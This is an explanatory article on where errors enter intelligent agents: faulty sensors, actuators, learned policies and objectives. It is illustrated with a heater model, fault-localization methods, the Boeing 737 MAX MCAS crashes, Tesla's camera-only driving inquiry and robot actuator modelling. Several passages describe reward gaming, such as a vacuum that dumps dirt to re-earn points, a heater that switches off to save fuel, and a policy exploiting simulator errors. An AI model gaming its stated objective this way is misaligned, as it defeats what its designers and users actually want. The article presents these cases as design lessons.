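# Sources of error in intelligent agents: sensing, acting, learning and the choice of objective

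## The parts of an agent and the four places where error enters

An intelligent agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Thermostats, chess programs, robots and language models that operate computers are all agents. Agents often fail because a sensor misreads, a motor slips, a learned rule is applied to a situation that never came up in training, or the designers write down a goal that differs from the one they have in mind. These faults can look the same from the outside, as when a room stays cold, but a repair for one often does nothing for another, so fixing an agent requires finding where the failure began.

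### The loop

The usual definition of an agent comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*: anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on that environment through actuators. A robot has cameras and range finders for sensors and motors for actuators. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by writing files, sending packets or changing what a screen shows. The definition is broad enough that *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides by Roli based on the same book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots.

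The agent and its environment form a loop. The world is in some true state *s*, and a sensor supplies an observation *o*, which may not match *s*. From its observations so far, the agent forms a belief about *s*, which Russell and Norvig describe as a best guess. For example, an automated taxi behind a large truck cannot see what is holding up the traffic, but it still has to decide what to do. The policy *p* is the rule that chooses an action *a* based on the observations and the beliefs drawn from them. The actuators then carry out an action *a′*, which may differ from *a*, the world moves to a new state, and the loop starts again.

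Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, model the gaps between *s* and *o* and between *a* and *a′* for a robot near a wall. The robot's sensor reads 3.1 metres, but the true distance may be somewhat different. The robot tries to move 0.7 metres and travels 0.8. They write such a move as advance(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the distance commanded and *y* the distance travelled, and the robot knows only *x*. If the actuator's error is at most *b*, each move made without sensing adds *b* to the robot's uncertainty about its position, so after two moves it may be off by 2*b*. A reading from a sensor with an error of at most *c* narrows the true distance to within *c* of that reading. Repeated readings can reduce the uncertainty further, because a cluster of readings around 3 makes a true value near 3 more probable, but they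 don't correct a sensor that is off by the same amount every time.

The outcome can be judged against two objectives. The intended objective, *U*, scores it by what the designers or users want. The stated objective, *R*, is what they tell, program or train the agent to pursue. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, draws the same distinction between an "intention function" and the agent's utility function, which each assign a number to every state of the world and ideally agree everywhere. The danger, according to Garcia, is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will end up in a state with a high utility score and a very low intention score.

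With this notation, the four errors are short to state:

- Sensing: *o* misreports *s*.
- Acting: *a′* differs from *a*.
- Policy: *p* is not the best policy for *R*.
- Objective: *R* differs from *U*.

A wrong belief comes from either a misleading observation or a bad conclusion drawn from a good observation. Drawing conclusions is part of the policy, so wrong beliefs do not need a separate category.

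Even the best policy can end badly. Russell and Norvig imagine a pedestrian who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has just fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet. Crossing was still rational, because rationality in their sense means maximizing the *expected* score, given what the agent has observed and what it already knows. No design can guarantee the best result in hindsight. Crossing a busy road without looking is irrational, however, because a good policy includes checking for traffic.

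### One heater, four faults

For example, a heater must hold a room at 20 degrees Celsius when it is 0 outside. Each unit of heat adds 2 degrees, so the heater should supply ten units. For now, *R* and *U* are the same objective, which is to keep the room as close to 20 degrees as possible.

The designers could write the policy in two ways. Without feedback, the heater calculates from the outdoor temperature that it needs ten units and commands that amount, regardless of what then happens in the room. With feedback, it waits for the room temperature to settle, reads the thermometer, and adds half a unit to its command for every degree below 20 or subtracts half a unit for every degree above.

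Suppose the valve delivers only 80% of the heat commanded. Without feedback, *a* is ten units, *a′* is eight, and the room stays at 16 degrees. With feedback, the heater measures a shortfall of 4 degrees and raises its command to 12 units, which brings the room to 19.2 degrees. The next correction raises the command to 12.4 units and the room to 19.84 degrees. The command eventually settles at 12.5 units, of which the valve delivers ten, and the room reaches 20 degrees even though the valve's error is unchanged.

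If the valve works correctly but the thermometer reads 2 degrees low, the heater without feedback brings the room to 20 degrees because it doesn't use the thermometer. The heater with feedback gets a reading of 18 when the room is at 20, so it adds heat until the reading is 20. The room is then at 22 and stays there. Feedback corrects the difference between the reading *o* and the target, but this error is between *o* and the actual temperature *s*.

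| Fault | Room without feedback | Room with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Valve delivers 80% | 16 | 20 |
| Thermometer reads 2 low | 20 | 22 |
| Both | 16 | 22 |

In general, if the valve delivers a fraction *k* of the command and the thermometer's error is *e* degrees (here −2), the room settles at 20*k* without feedback and at 20 − *e* with it. With feedback, the final temperature therefore depends on the thermometer's error instead of the valve's.

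The heater cannot identify the bad thermometer from its own data. When the room is at 22 degrees, the thermometer reads 20 and the heater commands 11 units, one more than it should need at 20. An accurate thermometer and a valve that delivers ten elevenths of the command would produce the same two numbers. To tell these cases apart, the heater needs another source of information, such as a second thermometer.

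A policy error can occur even when the thermometer and the valve both work. Suppose the heater learns its rule from experience on days when it is about 10 degrees outside. Five units are right on every such day, so the rule "supply five units" gets a perfect score in training. But when it is 0 outside, the rule heats the room to only 10 degrees, and at −10 the room is at freezing point. The objective was correct, but the training days were all mild, so the learned rule and the right rule never gave different answers. Russell and Norvig describe a similar error in the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

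The remaining fault is in the objective. If the designers set the heater's only objective as cutting the fuel bill, *R* is highest when the heater burns least. The best policy for *R* is to switch off, and the room falls to 0 degrees. A better thermometer or valve would not fix this, and neither would a cleverer policy, since the present one already earns the top score. Russell and Norvig describe a similar problem with a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. It can maximise its points by repeatedly cleaning up the dirt and dumping it back on the floor. They advise designers to reward the state they want, a clean floor, rather than the behaviour they expect to produce it.

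### Whose good intentions

"Good intentions" can be the designer's or the agent's. The designers of the fuel-saving heater had good intentions, since they wanted a warm room at a lower price. *U* represents what they wanted, but the heater they built pursues a different objective, *R*.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, speaking on the podcast AXRP (2021), uses "intent alignment" to mean that a system is trying to do what people want it to do. The feedback heater whose thermometer reads low has this property, so far as a heater can be said to try, but its room is still 2 degrees too warm. Having the right goal removes one source of error, but an agent can still act on a false reading, issue a command that the actuator garbles, or choose badly. It can also be wrong about what it is aiming at. For example, a household robot may aim to set whatever temperature its owner likes but wrongly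 believe that this is 23 degrees.

A correct *R* does not determine what the agent aims at either, because a policy learned from it may pursue something else that scored equally well in training. For simple agents, the word "intention" may not describe anything inside the machine. Russell and Norvig point out that a vacuum cleaner with a three-line program can be perfectly rational without representing its goal. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes estimating intention from numerical measures of an agent's behaviour, so that investigators can judge responsibility after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm.

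### Learning from reward

Many agents get their policy from reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm changes the policy to make actions that earn higher rewards more likely. The agent must sometimes try actions that look second-best, or it will never discover that one of them is better. It cannot learn what counts as better from its observations alone. In Russell and Norvig's example, a chess program perceives that it has checkmated its opponent, but nothing in that perception marks checkmate as good, so the designers have to supply a standard from outside. In reinforcement learning, the reward is that standard and plays the part of *R*.

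In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Andrew Ng (2022) illustrates the choice of objective with a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. A crash might earn a reward of −1,000, and a safe landing a positive reward that depends on how smooth it was. The designers choose the reward by hand, so they have to decide how much a bumpy ride matters compared with landing slightly off target.

If the trained helicopter then lands worse than a human pilot, either the learning or the reward could be at fault. Ng separates the two by scoring both landings with the same reward function. If the human's landing scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm has failed to find the better one. Otherwise, the reward needs to be changed. The same test works for the heaters. On a day at 0 degrees, a person who holds the room at 20 scores better on closeness to 20 than the five-unit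 rule, so the learning is at fault. The same person burns ten units while the fuel-saving heater burns none, so the person scores worse on fuel use and the objective is at fault. The test compares only two outcomes, and a reward that ranks these correctly may still rank others wrongly.

Helicopter controllers usually learn in a simulator, which is another possible source of error. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Ng checks the simulator first. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the simulator is the problem. Comparing scores is worthwhile only if that is not the case.

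### The substitution test

A more general way to locate a fault is the substitution test, which replaces one part of the agent with a perfect one and reruns the case to see whether the failure disappears. With the feedback heater that keeps the room at 22, installing an accurate thermometer brings the room to 20, but replacing the valve leaves it at 22, so the fault was in the thermometer.

Ng applies the test to a program that looks for Siamese cats in photographs. A detector draws a box around the cat, and a classifier names the breed from whatever is inside the box. When the program misses a Siamese cat, the engineer draws the box by hand and runs the classifier again. If the answer is now right, the error came from the detector; otherwise it came from the classifier. Repeating this over many errors shows which part is most worth improving. In an invented example from Ng's slides, a face-recognition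 system is right 85% of the time. Perfect removal of the background raises that to 85.1%, and perfect face detection to 91%.

The test also works on far less tidy agents. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied three navigation agents that follow verbal instructions through simulated buildings. When an agent's perception, memory, planning or decision-making produced a wrong output, they replaced it with an expert model's output and let the run continue. This repaired between 81% and 97% of the failures, depending on the agent and the part. Decision errors were the easiest to repair and memory errors the hardest. The expert had a map of the whole building. The test requires a near-perfect replacement part, which is hard to get outside a simulator.

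*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a reader of a failed run's transcript cannot tell what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. It proposes restarting the same agent from the same saved state and changing only the suspected item. Many researchers judge from the transcript instead, which takes less work. *CausalFlow* (2026) also uses reruns, and it adapts its definition of responsibility from Halpern and Pearl's work on causation. A step is responsible if replacing it and rerunning everything after it changes the outcome.

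An agent built on a language model can, by chance, fail on one run and succeed on the next. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) applied three general repair methods to 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the methods succeeded mainly by giving the system another try. Some reruns spoiled results that had been right. So a success after a substitution means little until we know how often the agent succeeds when rerun unchanged.

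A deeper limit is that several replacements may each prevent the same failure. With a weak valve, the heater without feedback stays at 16 degrees. It reaches 20 if the valve is replaced with a sound one, or if the weak valve stays and the policy is replaced with one that uses feedback. It is fair to blame both the valve, which did not deliver what the heater commanded, and the policy, which did not use the thermometer reading of 16.

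Investigators settle such ties by convention. Ng tests the parts in the order information passes through them and blames the first whose replacement fixes the problem, though he notes that when two parts work side by side, such as a car detector and a pedestrian detector, swapping their order may change the result slightly. Chen and colleagues blame the earliest error in the run. These rules are sensible for deciding what to work on next, but which error gets blamed depends partly on the rule. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, varies the model, its instructions and its tools separately where it can and labels the remaining cases "multi-cause or unknown", partly to avoid training a model to work around a broken tool. A feedback heater works around a faulty valve in the same way, keeping the room comfortable so that its owner doesn't notice the fault.

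The opposite case is harder to spot because replacing one part at a time never removes the failure. If the feedback heater has both the fuel-bill objective and the thermometer that reads 2 degrees low, replacing only the thermometer leaves the room at 0 degrees, and correcting only the objective brings it to 22. The room reaches 20 only when both are replaced.

In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They gave a team of four language-model agents 24 small arithmetic tasks and corrupted one or two of the messages the agents exchanged in each. In some tasks restoring either message was enough, and in others both had to be restored. Replacing one message at a time identified none of the repairs that needed both, but testing pairs as well recovered the full set of smallest repairs in all 24 tasks. Li and colleagues had a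 clean copy of every corrupted message, which an investigator of a real failure seldom has. Even without clean copies, it is useful to list the smallest sets of repairs that work instead of naming one faulty part. For the heater at 16 degrees, the list is "valve, or policy". For the heater with the wrong objective and the low thermometer, it is "objective and thermometer".

Sometimes replacing a part does not fix the agent because the agent lacks a part it needs. Ng describes a self-driving car whose car detector, pedestrian detector and path planner each match a human given the same inputs, while the car as a whole drives worse than a person. The planner never receives the lane markings, and the remedy is to add a part that detects them. The test also works only if the agent has separable parts. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no separate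 perception part to replace, and for such agents the investigator partly chooses where one failure point ends and the next begins.

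## A wrong sensor reading: the Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave too high a value for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When this angle is too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift.

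### What MCAS was for

The fullest account of the first crash is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's nose tended to rise too easily when pilots flew it by hand, with the flaps up, at a high angle of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

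In the version on the Lion Air aircraft, MCAS worked as follows:

1. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down. The threshold depended on speed, and the size of the movement on both speed and angle.
2. When the angle fell low enough, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
3. If a pilot pressed the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser, MCAS stopped and reset.
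4. If the angle still read too high five seconds later, MCAS issued another nose-down command.

The last step was based on the assumption that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance. If they only partly rebalanced it, each new command started from a lower position than the one before.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, and each feeds the flight-control computer on its own side. Only one of the two computers runs MCAS on a given flight. The left computer runs it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternate between flights. MCAS therefore read only one sensor on each flight.

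Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches, but it could start again. To stop it for good, they had to flip one of two cutout switches. This removed power from the stabiliser's motor, so they then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. On other 737s this blocks nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had altered the feature so that MCAS could operate while a pilot was pulling.

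### Eleven minutes over the Java Sea

A workshop in Florida had repaired the Lion Air aircraft's left sensor in 2017, replacing its worn vane and recording satisfactory test results. Mechanics fitted the sensor to the aircraft the day before the crash. Nobody noticed that its calibration was wrong, according to the list of contributing factors reproduced by BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents. From the take-off run until the recording ended, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, at one moment giving 18 degrees nose-up while the right gave 3 degrees nose-down. The aircraft's computers monitored the sensors' circuits for electrical faults, but a sensor whose circuits work can pass such a check even if its readings are always 21 degrees off.

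As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall. Messages then showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's and first officer's sides disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off, and retracted them about two minutes later.

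MCAS then activated 21 times in just over five minutes while the captain was flying. He kept pressing the trim switches, usually for several seconds at a time, and the stabiliser mostly stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units. He then handed control to the first officer, with the stabiliser at about 5.4 units. The first officer's presses were mostly shorter:

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS nose-down command | Stabiliser after it | First officer's nose-up trim | Stabiliser after it |
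|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second | 3.5 |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds, in two presses | 3.4 |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | – |

By the end, the first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. All 189 people on board died.

The same figures show no fault in the actuator. The stabiliser moved 2.0 and 2.1 units during the two eight-second commands and 1.0 unit during the four-second command, a steady rate of about a quarter of a unit per second. No learned policy was involved either, since engineers had written the rule and it worked the same way on the last activation as on the first. The pilots shared the system's objective, which was to stop the nose from rising too far.

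### Three repairs, any one of which might have been enough

The aircraft's second sensor allows a substitution test. If the right-hand computer had been running MCAS that morning, it would have received a reading of 3 degrees nose-down instead of the left-hand reading of 18 degrees nose-up, and MCAS would not have activated. The captain's column would still have shaken, but the stabiliser would have stayed where the pilots put it. By this test, the bad reading was a cause of the dives.

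A different rule for MCAS would also have prevented the accidents, even with the same bad sensor. The crew recovered from the first activation after losing 600 feet. If MCAS had been limited to one command until the reading returned to normal, the crew would still have had confusing instruments, but they could have controlled the aircraft.

The evening before, another Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same sensor fault, which came close to a real substitution test of the crew's response. The captain handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. When the first officer found the aircraft too heavy to hold, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. He later switched it back on, the nose dropped, and he switched it off again. They completed the flight of about an hour and a half and landed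 safely. Unlike the next crew, they had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who had warned them that the aircraft was diving.

The captain logged the airspeed and altitude messages and a warning light, but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn of either. The aircraft also lacked a working alert for the sensor fault. Boeing had intended every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. By mistake, the software enabled the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

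In the notation used for the heater, the smallest repairs for flight 610 are "sensor, or MCAS rule, or crew response". Much of the argument over the cause of the accidents is about which of these three should be called the cause.

### The investigators' dispute

Bellamy (2019) reported in *Aviation Today* that the Indonesian committee, KNKT, listed 89 findings and named no single cause. It also listed nine contributing factors, which Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarises. A factor counts as contributing if its absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, which is a substitution test in terms of probability. The factors include reliance on a single sensor, the undetected calibration error, the missing log entries and the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate and noted that neither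 the flight manual nor the training mentioned it. But it also found weaknesses in the crew's performance that instructors had recorded before. The first officer spent minutes finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the crew never identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor reached 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. MCAS commanded the nose down four times. The crew countered with the trim switches and then used the cutout switches, but reported that trimming by hand did not work. Ethiopia's investigators concluded that the probable cause was repeated MCAS commands triggered by wrong sensor data, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

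The NTSB, the US accident investigator, objected that the Ethiopian report left out evidence on why the sensor failed. The NTSB found that the vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. It also called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, since Boeing had informed all MAX operators four months before the second crash. French investigators also wanted a closer look at the crew's actions, according to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played an even greater part than the design.

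Comparing the accidents suggests that the design was the main thing to fix. One sensor had a calibration error and the other was probably hit by a bird, so no single improvement to the sensors would have prevented both faults. Of the two crews that crashed, only the Ethiopian pilots used the cutout switches. In both accidents, a program acted repeatedly on a reading from one sensor. The crew's response still mattered, as the flight from Denpasar shows, but it was an unreliable last defence, since only one of the three crews described here landed, and that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit.

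### Averaging, comparing and voting

The obvious remedy for a bad sensor is to add more sensors, but how much this helps depends on the kind of error. Suppose that each of *n* sensors reports the true angle plus a bias *b* that they all share, plus a random error. If the random errors are independent and have a typical size (standard deviation) of *σ*, the typical error of the average is

√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*).

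Adding sensors reduces only the second term. With no bias and *σ* = 2 degrees, going from one sensor to four reduces the typical error from 2 degrees to 1. With a shared bias of 21 degrees and the same *σ*, it reduces the error only from 21.1 degrees to 21.0.

On flight 610 only one sensor had the bias. Averaging the readings of 18 and −3 degrees gives 7.5, which is still 10.5 degrees too high if the right sensor was correct. Comparing the readings is more useful, because a gap of 21 degrees shows that at least one must be wrong, although it does not show which. The sensible response is to stop using both, which is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

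With a third sensor, the system can vote by taking the median reading. If the third sensor also read −3, the median would be −3 and the faulty sensor would have no effect. Suppose each sensor fails on a fraction *p* = 1/1,000 of flights, independently of the others. The median can be badly wrong only if at least two sensors fail on the same flight, which happens on about 3*p*² of flights, or three in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single sensor.

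This gain depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that on one flight in 10,000, ice or a workshop's calibration mistake affects all three sensors in the same way. This adds 100 bad flights per million, far more than the three from independent failures. Voting can't detect the error on those flights because the sensors agree. A fourth sensor of the same kind would barely help, but a different kind of instrument might.

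### How far to believe one alarm

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is true from three quantities: how common the danger is, how often the alarm catches it and how often the alarm sounds when there is no danger. Suppose 100 out of a million flights come close to a stall, and a sensor sounds the alarm on 99% of those flights and on one in 1,000 of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, but the danger is usually rare and the sensor usually good. There will be 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the probability that any one alarm is true is 99/1,099, or about 9%.

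A second sensor changes this a great deal:

| What the sensors show | Dangerous flights | Safe flights | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor sounds the alarm | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Both do, with independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| First does, second does not | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Both do, but half of the false alarms have a shared cause | 98 | 500 | 16% |

Flight 610 resembled the third row, with one sensor reading far higher than the other, but MCAS had access only to the first sensor. Each time MCAS reset, it read the same vane with the same error, so the later readings added almost no evidence to the first reading. MCAS still issued a new command after each one.

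A 9% chance of a stall still deserves a response, because stalls can kill people. Boeing had records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the column shaker went off. Crews returned to the departure airport on 21 of them, diverted to another airport on three and continued to their destination on five. Landing early does little harm if the alarm is false. Similarly, weak evidence can justify one small nose-down movement if the pilots can easily reverse it, but twenty such movements need much better evidence.

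### What the regulators changed

The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to fly again on 18 November 2020, subject to changes in the software, the aircraft and crew training. Some of these changes made a bad reading less likely or easier to detect, while others limited the harm it could do.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Repairs sensing |
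| Airlines test the angle-of-attack sensors before an aircraft returns to service | Repairs sensing |
| The AOA DISAGREE alert works on every MAX | Repairs sensing, for the crew |
| MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes too high | Limits the damage |
| Pilots can always overcome the MCAS command with the control column | Limits the damage |
| Crews get revised checklists and simulator training | Limits the damage |

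The comparison would have switched MCAS off on both accident flights, when the sensors differed by 21 and 59 degrees. But if both sensors read 21 degrees too high, they would agree and MCAS would act. The aircraft would then depend on its crew and on the limits to MCAS's command. Those limits also work for sensor faults nobody has foreseen, so they are worth having even when the sensors seem reliable.

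### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

A current inquiry into Tesla centres on doubts about the sensors used by its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which drives the car under a human driver's supervision. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. If one camera breaks, the others can compensate, but fog causes errors in all of them at once. Tesla therefore added software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and to warn the driver.

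In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether this detection works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that FSD either failed to detect that glare or airborne material was impairing its view, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The alleged defect is the missing warning, so the case resembles the absent AOA DISAGREE message more than the miscalibrated vane.

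How much of the fault lies with the cameras is still unclear. If an image full of glare contains enough detail for a person to pick out the car ahead, the error lies in the learned policy that interprets the image, as it does when software misclassifies an object in plain view. Replaying the same scenes with radar data added would help show whether the lack of radar mattered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

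Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended using only cameras by arguing that conflicting sensors confuse the software. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is right, and a car at speed has no response as simple as switching off MCAS. The car can still slow down and alert the driver, but only if it detects that its view is poor.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". By early December 2026 NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the inquiry.

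## Actions that do not come out as chosen: robots and a file-moving assistant

The stabiliser on the two 737 MAX aircraft moved as MCAS commanded, but the command was based on a wrong sensor reading. In other cases, an agent reads its surroundings correctly and chooses a sensible action *a*, but its actuators carry out a different action *a′*. This can happen when a motor responds late, a leg breaks, or a command typed into a computer fails without anyone noticing.

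### Motors that respond late

Engineers usually train walking robots in simulation, because trial and error on a real robot can take weeks and involves sudden, chaotic movements. In a simple simulation, a joint immediately produces whatever force the controller commands. But in a real joint, the command passes through several layers of software, a motor, gears and sometimes a spring, so the force arrives late and differs somewhat from the one commanded.

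Even a short delay can ruin a policy that ignores it. Suppose a joint is 10 degrees from its target, and at each step the policy orders a movement that would cancel the error it observes. If every order takes effect one step late, the policy keeps correcting errors that its earlier orders are about to remove:

| Error in degrees at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
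| No delay, full corrections | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step late, full corrections | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| One step late, half corrections | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 |

If there is a delay and each correction covers the whole error, the joint swings back and forth forever. Correcting half the error each time lets the joint settle, but a simulator without delays rewards full corrections, so the policy learns to make them and fails on the real joint. The heater with feedback avoided this problem by waiting for the room temperature to settle, but a walking robot would fall over while it waited.

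Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, dealt with the delays by learning them from data. Their robot, ANYmal, is a four-legged machine the size of a medium dog, with 12 joints that each have a spring in the drive. They proceeded in four steps:

1. A simple controller moved the robot's feet along wave-shaped paths while the researchers pushed the robot around. They recorded each joint's speed, its torque (turning force) and the gap between its commanded and actual angle. Less than four minutes of recording, at 400 readings a second from 12 joints, gave over a million samples.
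2. They trained a small neural network, the actuator network, to predict a joint's torque from its speeds and angle gaps at the present moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The short history helps the network infer what is going on inside the actuator, which the sensors cannot measure directly.
3. They put the network into the simulator, between the policy's commands and the simulated body.
4. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning in this simulator and copied it to the real robot.

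The network's typical error on data from later walking tests was 0.97 newton metres, compared with 5.74 for a model that assumes instant, perfect motors. The joints produced at most 40 newton metres of torque.

To test whether this mattered, Hwangbo and colleagues trained two more policies in the same way, changing only the actuator model. One used perfect motors. The other used a hand-built model that included the actuator's own control software and several delays, which they had tuned for more than a week. With either policy, the real robot fell before completing a single step. Its limbs shook violently, probably because of the delays. With the policy trained using the actuator network, the robot walked for five minutes without a failure. Other policies trained with that network raised the robot's speed record from 1.2 to 1.5 metres a second and got it back on its feet from all nine fallen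 positions tried.

The smallest repair was to change either the motors or the policy. Hwangbo and colleagues changed the policy, so the real motors stayed as slow as before. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead makes the real motors behave like a reference model, so that a policy trained on that model gets the response it was trained on.

### From four legs to two

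Hwangbo and colleagues could measure torque at each joint, but many humanoid robots have no reliable sensor for it. Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, therefore learned from movement alone. They recorded 6.5 minutes of walking by a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and replayed the same commands in a simulator. If the real robot goes from state *s* to *f*(*s*, *a*) and the simulated one to *f*ₛᵢₘ(*s*, *a*), the network learns a correction *μ* that minimises the average of

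‖*f*(*s*, *a*) − *f*ₛᵢₘ(*s*, *a* + *μ*)‖².

The corrected command *a* + *μ* plays the part of *a′*. It makes the simulated joints move as the real ones did.

The replay has to start with the right forces under the feet. Raising the simulated robot by 2 millimetres halves the force from the ground, and the network would then learn to correct for this starting error instead of for the motors' behaviour. Fey and colleagues solved most of this problem by first estimating the position of the feet from the robot's joint and balance sensors.

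Policies trained with the correction used 20% less torque at the same running speeds and had 43% less error when pulling with a set force. With the correction, the robot ran at 3 metres a second when commanded to, whereas the uncorrected policy overheated the motors within seconds and triggered a protective shutdown. This comparison isolates the effect of the correction less well than Hwangbo and colleagues' comparison did, because the uncorrected policies also trained with randomly varied robot properties, which can make a policy overcautious. But a separate replay with identical commands and starting positions showed that the correction had improved the actuator model, cutting the mismatch in total torque between simulator and robot by 69%.

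Optimisation makes actuator errors worse, because a policy can learn to depend on them. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot that can jump only because the simulator overestimates what its motors can do. In a similar case, Fey and colleagues' robot could copy a recorded jump with or without the correction. When they trained both policies further to jump higher, the uncorrected one failed on landing and the corrected one landed safely, even when pushed. The correction leaves out the effect of motor temperature, which changes too slowly to show up clearly in a few minutes of data.

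### A robot that loses a leg

An actuator model describes the motors as they were during the recording. Hwangbo and colleagues' policies kept working after more than three months of wear and even with a spring three times stiffer, but a missing leg is a much bigger change. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) enabled a six-legged robot to recover from such damage without identifying what was broken.

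The algorithm does most of its work before the damage, in a simulation of the intact robot. Each gait is a list of 36 numbers that set how the joints swing. A map sorts the gaits by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, in five levels from never to always, so with six legs it has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The algorithm fills some cells with random gaits. It then repeatedly picks a stored gait, changes it slightly and simulates the new gait, which it keeps if the matching cell is empty or holds a slower gait. After 40 million rounds, or about two weeks on one computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits. Some of them hardly use a particular leg, which makes them useful if the robot loses that leg.

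When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it tries the most promising gait in the map for a few seconds and measures its speed with a depth camera. It then updates its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. Ignoring measurement noise, the rule after a first test is

new prediction = old prediction + *k* × (measured speed − predicted speed),

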